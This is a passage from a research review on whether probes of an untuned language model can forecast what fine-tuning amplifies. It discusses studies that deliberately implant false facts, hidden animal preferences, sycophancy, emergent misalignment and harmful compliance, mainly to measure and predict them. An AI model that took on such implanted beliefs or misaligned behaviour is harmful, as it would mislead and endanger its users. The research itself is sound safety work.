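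The surviving latents also had causal effects. Minder and colleagues added selected chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. They ranked the top 3,176 latents by Δ. For the first nine tokens measured in each answer, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the lower half closed 6%. With the first crosscoder, ranking by Δ didn't identify the important latents.

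On this evidence, chat-tuning produces some features that the base model either lacks or represents only faintly, but the crosscoder can't tell which. Minder and colleagues also point out that it can't tell a new latent from an old one that now activates on different inputs, which is close to the distinction between new directions and repurposed ones. The crosscoder also misses much of the change. Over whole answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured.

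The chat model's activations were larger overall, so even the features it shared with the base model were scaled up. This is another reason to measure amplification by comparing the variance along a concept's direction with the average variance at its layer.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one small topic causes small, rare changes, which an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss. It has a limited number of active latents, and its training objective favors using them for common features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) changes the objective to compensate. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and trains the rest to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also adds texts in which the two models answered the same kinds of prompt, which should bring out how the models differ.

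They tested the method on ten models deliberately fine-tuned on narrow material. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial or bad medical advice and became misaligned more generally, and one had acquired a liking for cats by training on lists of numbers. They steered each model with the three latents whose vectors had grown most relative to the original model. In all ten models, at least one of these latents controlled the trained behaviour, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no latent stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

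Steering the original model, before the narrow fine-tuning, often produced the trained behaviour too. Kassem and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning activates a latent capability. That is plausible for misalignment, since Wang and colleagues found the same effect with directions learned from pretraining text. It is less plausible for the cake recipe. The original model correctly rejected the 450°F claim, and adding the latent's vector made it agree, but it presumably had no representation of this particular falsehood. Perhaps the vector pushes the model towards talk of baking and high temperatures, which it can already produce. Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but they may respond even if the model's own activations rarely vary along it.

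The results for the cat-loving model fit this reading. Steering the original model with that model's latent mostly increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, while the specific preference for cats appeared only after fine-tuning.

Narrow fine-tuning can also leave a trace in a model's activations on text unrelated to the training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly tuned models. For each one, they ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the original and tuned versions and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into lists of tokens, 20% to 80% of the tokens related to the training topic. Adding the differences to the tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data.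 An AI agent that could see these results and ask five questions identified the broad topic for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask fifty questions but not see the results.

If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, the projection v·h shifts by v·c for every input. Its average changes, but its variance and a probe's AUC stay the same, so this isn't amplification in the sense of greater variance. The tuned model behaves as though the topic represented by v were always slightly present. The direction may constantly push the output towards that topic without distinguishing any better between texts about it and other texts.

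The shift seems to be partly overfitting. Every training document concerned the same subject, so a constant shift toward that subject helped the model predict all of them. When the researchers replaced the tuned model's activation along the shift with the original model's, predictions got worse on the training topic, but on ordinary text they improved in two of the three models tested. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. For one Llama model, a tenth as much ordinary text as training text was enough, although the model also learned the false facts less well.

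*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* reports little or no trace of this kind after broad chat-tuning. Results on emergent misalignment and implanted facts usually come from models trained on narrow datasets, so they may not apply to ordinary chat models. A single strong direction that controls the new behaviour may be typical after training on one subject but much less typical after training on thousands.

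### Searching backwards from what changed

Most of these studies start from a behaviour or difference that has already appeared and look for its origin. They can show that fine-tuning reused an existing direction, but not how often it reuses such directions, because they don't examine the ones that stayed the same. Predicting which concepts will grow requires the probability that a concept grows given that it was decodable. These studies give at best the probability that a concept was decodable given that it grew. In the invented table of ten concepts at the start, the first probability was 33% and the second was 100%.

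Wang and colleagues' dictionary held 2.1 million latents learned from pretraining text, and ten of them had the strongest control over misalignment. If nearly all the latents were present to some degree in the model before the narrow training, a latent that was present had only about a 1 in 210,000 chance of being one of the ten.

Even if the forecast only covers concepts useful for the training task, which is a much shorter list, those concepts can be hard to identify in advance. Emergent misalignment is surprising because the useful concept was not obvious. A person reading thousands of examples of insecure code would list software vulnerabilities before a toxic persona. Wang and colleagues similarly note that the concepts people use to describe the task differ from those that describe its effects. Detecting a persona feature after training also doesn't show that it could have been predicted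 beforehand.

Selection also weakens the causal tests, which steered only latents whose activation had risen. The tests don't show whether steering some of the unchanged latents would have caused just as much misbehaviour. If steering many of them would, the rise in these ten latents' activation would explain less than it seems to.

| Study | How the concept was chosen | What happened to the direction | Were decodable but unchanged concepts counted? |
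|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Named in advance | Truthfulness preserved, refusal mostly new | Yes, but only truthfulness |
| Lee and colleagues | Named in advance | Toxic directions kept and bypassed | Toxicity is itself such a case |
| Ward and colleagues | Behaviour of the tuned model | Repurposed | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Largest rise after tuning | Amplified | In the dictionary, but not in the causal tests |
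| Minder and colleagues | All latents in a shared dictionary | Many shared, some new or greatly amplified | Yes, as shared latents, without probe scores |
| Kassem and colleagues | Largest difference between models | Amplified or new | No, only the top three latents tested |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* | Average difference between models | Constant shift | No |

The two studies that chose their concepts in advance give less support to the prediction that fine-tuning amplifies existing directions than the studies that worked backwards from the effects of fine-tuning. Truthfulness, refusal and toxicity all have some bearing on what the models were being trained to do, but neither study showed that fine-tuning amplified an existing direction for any of them. Three concepts are far too few to estimate how often amplification occurs, and researchers probably chose these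 three because they expected something interesting.

Fine-tuning also did not generally make harmfulness easier to decode in Weng and colleagues' models. The same was true of nearly all the general sentence properties that Mendelson and Belinkov tested. Neither study tracked whether fine-tuning changed the feature directions themselves.

Researchers could use a crosscoder to test whether probe accuracy in the base model predicts amplification. A crosscoder gives each latent a decoder vector for each model, so they could measure how accurately a probe detects each latent's concept in the base model, then check whether higher accuracy goes with a larger increase in vector length after fine-tuning. Most of the sample would be shared latents, which Minder and colleagues left relatively unexplored.

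## Forecasts made before training

Researchers found the persona features and backtracking directions of the previous section only after the fine-tuning that made them interesting. A real forecast requires measuring the untuned model, perhaps together with the training data, and recording a prediction before training. Several groups have done this or come close. None of them predicted whether fine-tuning would amplify a given direction, but their results show which measurements carry any information about fine-tuning and how hard it can be to beat a simple guess. In most of the recent studies, the "untuned" model is a chat model that is then fine-tuned further, not a base model.

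### Forecasting accuracy from probe scores

The performance prediction is the easiest to test, because the outcome is a single number per model. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz tested it on 25 language models of BERT's generation in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022). They fitted probes for seven sentence properties, such as verb tense and the depth of the grammatical tree, at each of 12 layers, giving 84 probe accuracies per model. They tried several kinds of classifier and kept the best, so not every probe was linear. They then fine-tuned each model on six yes-or-no language tasks and used linear regression to predict fine-tuned accuracy from the probe accuracies.

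The test was five-fold cross-validation, so the predictions for each fifth of the models came from a regression fitted on the other four fifths. The baseline was the same regression on random numbers instead of probe accuracies. With the best three of the 84 accuracies, the root-mean-square error was 42% to 81% lower than the baseline's, depending on the task.

A regression on random numbers is a weak baseline because it does worse than guessing the average. The paper's formulas imply that the baseline had as many random features as the regression had probe scores. If so, with 20 models to fit and 12 random features, the standard formula puts the baseline's error at about 1.8 times the spread of the outcomes. Guessing the average, without using any probe, would then reduce error by about 42% relative to the baseline. When Zhu and colleagues used all 12 layers of a single probing task, the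 average reduction ranged from 38% to 43% across the six tasks, which is no better than guessing the average.

With only three features, guessing the average would show a reduction of about 9%, so the three-probe result improves on that. But Zhu and colleagues picked the best of 95,284 possible triples of the 84 accuracies for each task, using the same 25 models. By a rough calculation, the best triple from 84 columns of pure noise would show a reduction of about a third. The 42% reduction for judging whether one sentence follows from another is not far above that, but the reductions of 73% to 81% on four of the other tasks are far above it.

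The 25 models also vary less than their number suggests. Five are ordinary pretrained models, and the other 20 are copies of four of these that the researchers damaged by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text. A model in the held-out fifth was therefore usually closely related to some of the models used for fitting. On the task of spotting duplicate questions, RoBERTa and its damaged copies scored above 90% and most other models around 80%, so a regression that only distinguished the RoBERTa models from the rest would have done well.

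Linear probing and fine-tuning can rank image models differently. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He and colleagues, 2021) reported that a network pretrained to fill in hidden patches of pictures did worse under linear probing than a network pretrained to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. After full fine-tuning, the order reversed, so a developer who chose by probe score would have picked the one that did worse after fine-tuning. He and colleagues' explanation was that the patch-filling network had learned strong features that a linear classifier couldn't use well. This limits how far the result from Zhu and colleagues extends but doesn't contradict it, since their models came from more similar kinds of pretraining.

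Neither result shows which feature fine-tuning amplifies because, as with Mehri and Schütze's results, a tuned model can be accurate whether or not the direction was amplified. The probes that best predict performance may also test features unrelated to the task. For detecting duplicate questions, the best set of three probes tested tense at layers 8 and 12 and tree depth at layer 6, but this doesn't show that learning the task amplifies tense. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the layers whose scores predict best are not necessarily those where the probes are most accurate. Their regression compared different models, whereas a forecast about amplification compares concepts within one model.

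### Pushing a model with its future training data

A base model's probe score does not depend on the data later used for fine-tuning. Newer forecasts take that data into account. *TuneAhead* (2026), for instance, predicts fine-tuning performance from dataset statistics and what it calls short probe signals.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used the data to predict side effects. (This is a third group whose first author is named Wang.) Fine-tuning can give a model preferences that nobody can see in the training examples, as with the model that learned to like cats from lists of numbers. Their method predicts such changes without updating any weights:

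1. Run every training example through the untuned model and average the activations at the last token, layer by layer. Call the average m.
2. While the untuned model answers test questions, replace each activation a with a + α·m at every layer, where α sets the strength.
3. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question.

The test used Qwen3-14B, an open chat model from Alibaba, and four datasets that each favour one animal, place or leader. People and language models had first removed examples with a visible link to the favoured subject. The figures are the percentage of answers that name that subject when someone asks the model for its favourite in that category.

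| Favoured thing | Untuned model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but far too small a change, and for New York it predicted the wrong direction. Its average error was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change.

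Results on safety were similar. The untuned model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts, and after fine-tuning on four other datasets the rate was between 41.85% and 47.85%. The forecast was off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. Forecasts made by adding random vectors, an easier baseline to beat, were off by 9.3 points, so the direction of the data's average activation does matter.

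The choice of the strength α makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took "the best result" as the prediction. Judging by their published figures, "best" seems to mean the highest rate. On one safety dataset they reported the 52.1% from α = 2, although α = 1 gave 46.9%, which was closer to the true 44.85%. At α = 0 the method returns the untuned model's rate, so taking the highest rate can never predict a fall. The method got the sign right in seven of these eight cases, but always predicting a rise would have done equally well.

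The method was most successful at separating biased data from ordinary data. On ordinary data, the predicted shifts stayed below a cutoff that Wang and colleagues set separately for each model and task. The method also took less computing time than fine-tuning, about 450 seconds compared with 1,708 to 2,519.

Persona vectors give a forecast that is closer to the direction prediction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy. To predict what a dataset will do, one compares its responses with the model's own responses to the same prompts:

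push = average of v·h over training responses − average of v·h over the model's own responses

Suppose the activations for a dataset of flattering answers average 2.0 along the sycophancy direction. For a model whose own answers average 0.5, the difference is 1.5. For a model whose own answers already average 1.9, the difference is 0.1, so training on the data should change little. A sycophancy probe could be equally accurate in both models, even though the forecasts differ.

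*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the correlations between such projections and later changes in behaviour as strong. But forecasters have to choose the traits in advance, and a correlation with behaviour doesn't prove that the tuned model still represents the trait along the same direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. Persona vectors taken from base-model checkpoints, some from early in pretraining, still steered the fully trained chat model. The paper concludes that later training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses a trait, and that suppression happens mostly in preference training. So these directions seem to last, but fine-tuning can either weaken or strengthen a trait's expression, and finding the direction in the base model doesn't show which will happen.

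### How much depends on the data

Forecasts that use training data suggest that probe accuracy leaves out relevant information because it describes only the model. The cleanest test of this idea comes from work that didn't make forecasts.

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data. The model usually refused harmful requests, but preference training on 378,341 pairs of responses raised its compliance rate from close to zero to 7.6% when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

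To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that triggered the flaw. They ran the tuned model's harmful answers and the earlier model's harmless ones through the earlier model, and averaged the difference in activations. They then ranked the training pairs by how well the difference between the preferred and rejected responses aligned with this vector, changed the top 30,000 pairs, and repeated the preference training from the same starting point.

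| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap preferred and rejected in random pairs | 5.0% |
| Swap preferred and rejected in top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |

All five runs started from identical weights, so a probe fitted to the starting model would have given the same score, and the same forecast, for each. The method's vector can't be used as a forecast because it depends on answers from the tuned model. Half of the method could be, though, because computing the difference between the two responses in a pair requires only the starting model. Averaging those differences over a whole dataset would predict how training would push the model, much as persona vectors do.

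The largest test of real forecasts supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group behind persona vectors) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour with multiple-choice questions. For each combination, the forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would significantly increase the behaviour. They held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so each of the 426 test cases combined a new model with new data.

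The forecaster uses a logistic regression to combine four numbers. An AI agent reads the dataset and rates how coherently the data push towards the behaviour in question and how strongly they push towards any bad behaviour. The other two numbers are how often that behaviour increased in the training cases and how often the untuned model already picks the bad answer.

The forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80, while leading language models that made predictions from a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so forecasting 22% every time would score 0.172. The forecaster's score was about a fifth lower, a useful but modest improvement.

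Nearly all the weight in the regression was on the data's broad push towards bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the type of behaviour did, and that the untuned model's rate of a behaviour predicted the outcome only weakly. A probe might do better because it reads activations rather than behaviour, but it would have to beat the AUC of 0.80 that the agent achieved without using activations.

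Earlier successful forecasts also involved the training data. Mehri and Schütze predicted performance very well from probe scores, but they chose which fact to probe based on what the fine-tuning task required. Lovering and colleagues predicted how much evidence against the shortcut the training data had to contain, which is also a property of the data.

Even the model and the data together leave out the training recipe. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five chat models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed nearly the same line across models and settings:

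Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

A line fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Its input is the tuned model's behaviour in the training domain, so it can reduce the testing needed after training but can't provide a forecast before training.

The slope b depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. For the spread from medical to home-repair advice, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If a model is unsafe 50% of the time in the training domain and 16% elsewhere, further training that raises the first rate to 84% would raise the second to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. The starting model and its probe scores are the same in both cases. They saw no such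 effect for sycophancy, which spread to the other domains regardless of which layers they trained.

### Random directions as a baseline

A concept's direction improves a forecast only if it predicts better than arbitrary directions do. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, show how well arbitrary directions can predict. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on narrow sets of bad data, such as risky financial advice or insecure code, then scored how harmless the tuned models' answers were to hundreds of unrelated questions. Some questions drew far more harmful answers than others, and they asked whether the models' activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions those would be.

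For each question, they recorded the final-layer activation, measured its projection onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They then predicted the harmlessness scores from these 150 numbers with Lasso, a regression that sets many of its weights to zero. In cross-validation, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores between questions. With shuffled scores, the figure was slightly below zero, which is about what predicting the average score for every question would give. Activations from the original pretrained model worked about as well as those from the chat model (averages of 40% and 41%).

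By comparison, the pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the tuned model's, explaining about 9% of the variation. So the activations held much more information about the tuned model's scores than the pretrained model's scores did.

This is less mysterious than it sounds. Random projections preserve the layout of a set of points quite well. With 150 directions, the squared distance between two activations typically comes out within about 12% of its true value, up to a constant factor. Questions about similar topics have similar activations, and the topic of a question presumably affects how much harm a badly behaved model can do with its answer. (Squaring the projections loses some of this information, but evidently not all of it.)

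Anyone who found that a probe direction for harmfulness predicted these scores would therefore have to show that it predicted them better than 150 directions chosen without any concept in mind. Zhang and colleagues didn't run that comparison. A fair comparison would also use the same number of directions on each side, since 150 adjustable weights can fit much more than one can. Their result shows that a moderately good prediction doesn't require a concept probe, but it leaves open whether a concept probe would help.

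Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to the tuned model's scores on some questions and tested it on others, so it wasn't strictly a forecast either. It could make predictions before training only if its fitted weights carried over to a new fine-tuning run.

In another part of the same paper, random directions were poor predictors of whether fine-tuning would move a test prompt's activations in the same way as those of the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues took the main directions along which the training prompts' activations varied before fine-tuning, and computed how much of each test prompt's activation lay within them. With 16 of these directions, at layer 32 and the last token of each prompt, a curve fitted to this amount explained 73% of the variation in how similarly the activations moved, compared with 5% for 16 random directions. At the final layer, the figures were 30%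 and 3%.

The difference arises partly because the first analysis could learn a separate weight for each random direction, whereas the second reduced all the directions to one number. But the second result is more relevant to amplification because it concerns what happens to activations. Its predictor came from the training data and forecasts how far a change will spread from training prompts to other prompts, but not which concept will change.

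### A drift shared by all fine-tuned models

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested the most varied set of predictors in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models, one of them a base model, towards 24 traits such as sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation, using 50 example answers for each. After training a model towards one trait, they measured how far each of the other 23 had moved and checked which predictors could rank these changes. The scores below are Spearman correlations.

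| Predictor of the side effects of supervised fine-tuning | What it requires | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the same fine-tuning in the other two models | Fine-tuning other models | 0.71 |
| Side effects of a system prompt that asks for the trait | The untuned model | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of training towards the other traits | Other fine-tuned copies of the model | 0.58 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, from the test definitions | Nothing from the model | about 0.35 |
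| Shifts after fine-tuning on neutral data | Neutral fine-tuned copies of the model | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | Psychological studies | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | The untuned model | 0.24 |
| The reverse side effect, from the second trait to the first | Fine-tuning towards the second trait | 0.18 |

The strongest forecast that uses only the untuned model comes from Hunter and colleagues, who put eight of the training examples into the prompt and measured how the other traits changed. These changes predicted the side effects of fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.67 in the base model but only 0.16 in the chat version of the same model. Like the system prompt, this predictor reflects both the model and the intended training.

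None of the predictors uses the geometry of directions in the untuned model. One set of instructions told Claude to assume that side effects follow the alignment between trait directions, but Claude could not measure any directions. Its forecasts were not clearly better with any of the instructed theories than when it guessed freely.

The average over other traits forecasts as well as the system prompt, even though it ignores which trait the training targets. This casts some doubt on the idea that good forecasts depend on the training data. Much of how a model changes in fine-tuning is apparently the same whatever it is trained on. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model, the drift was back towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, its correlation with the difference between the base and chat models was 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards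 the middle of the scale.

Anyone can measure the difference between a base model and its chat model before fine-tuning the chat model further, so it may be reasonable to forecast that the chat model will move part of the way back to its base model. Hunter and colleagues tested this forecast against the drift, but not directly against the side effects of each run. A similar drift could explain the New York result, where fine-tuning on ordinary data cut the preference from 75.8% to 0.8%, but nobody checked whether that model's base version had the preference.

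Drift also appears in activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base towards 24 traits and measured how the average activation on 50 neutral prompts shifted at layer 31. The 24 shifts shared a component that made up about 52% of the length of each. If they had nothing else in common, any two would have a cosine similarity of about 0.27 (0.52²). All 276 pairs had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84. Random directions in a space this large would have a cosine similarity near zero.

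Once Hunter and colleagues removed the common component, traits that looked like opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than randomly chosen pairs (p = 0.68). This also counts against forecasting from the geometry of trait directions, at least in this one model. They measured the drift after training, so it isn't itself a predictor, but it is a reason to include a control in any test of the direction prediction. If a probe direction happens to overlap with the common component, activations will move along it after almost any fine-tuning, even training unrelated to the concept. To rule this out, a researcher would have to fine-tune a second copy of the model on neutral data and count only growth beyond what occurs in that copy.
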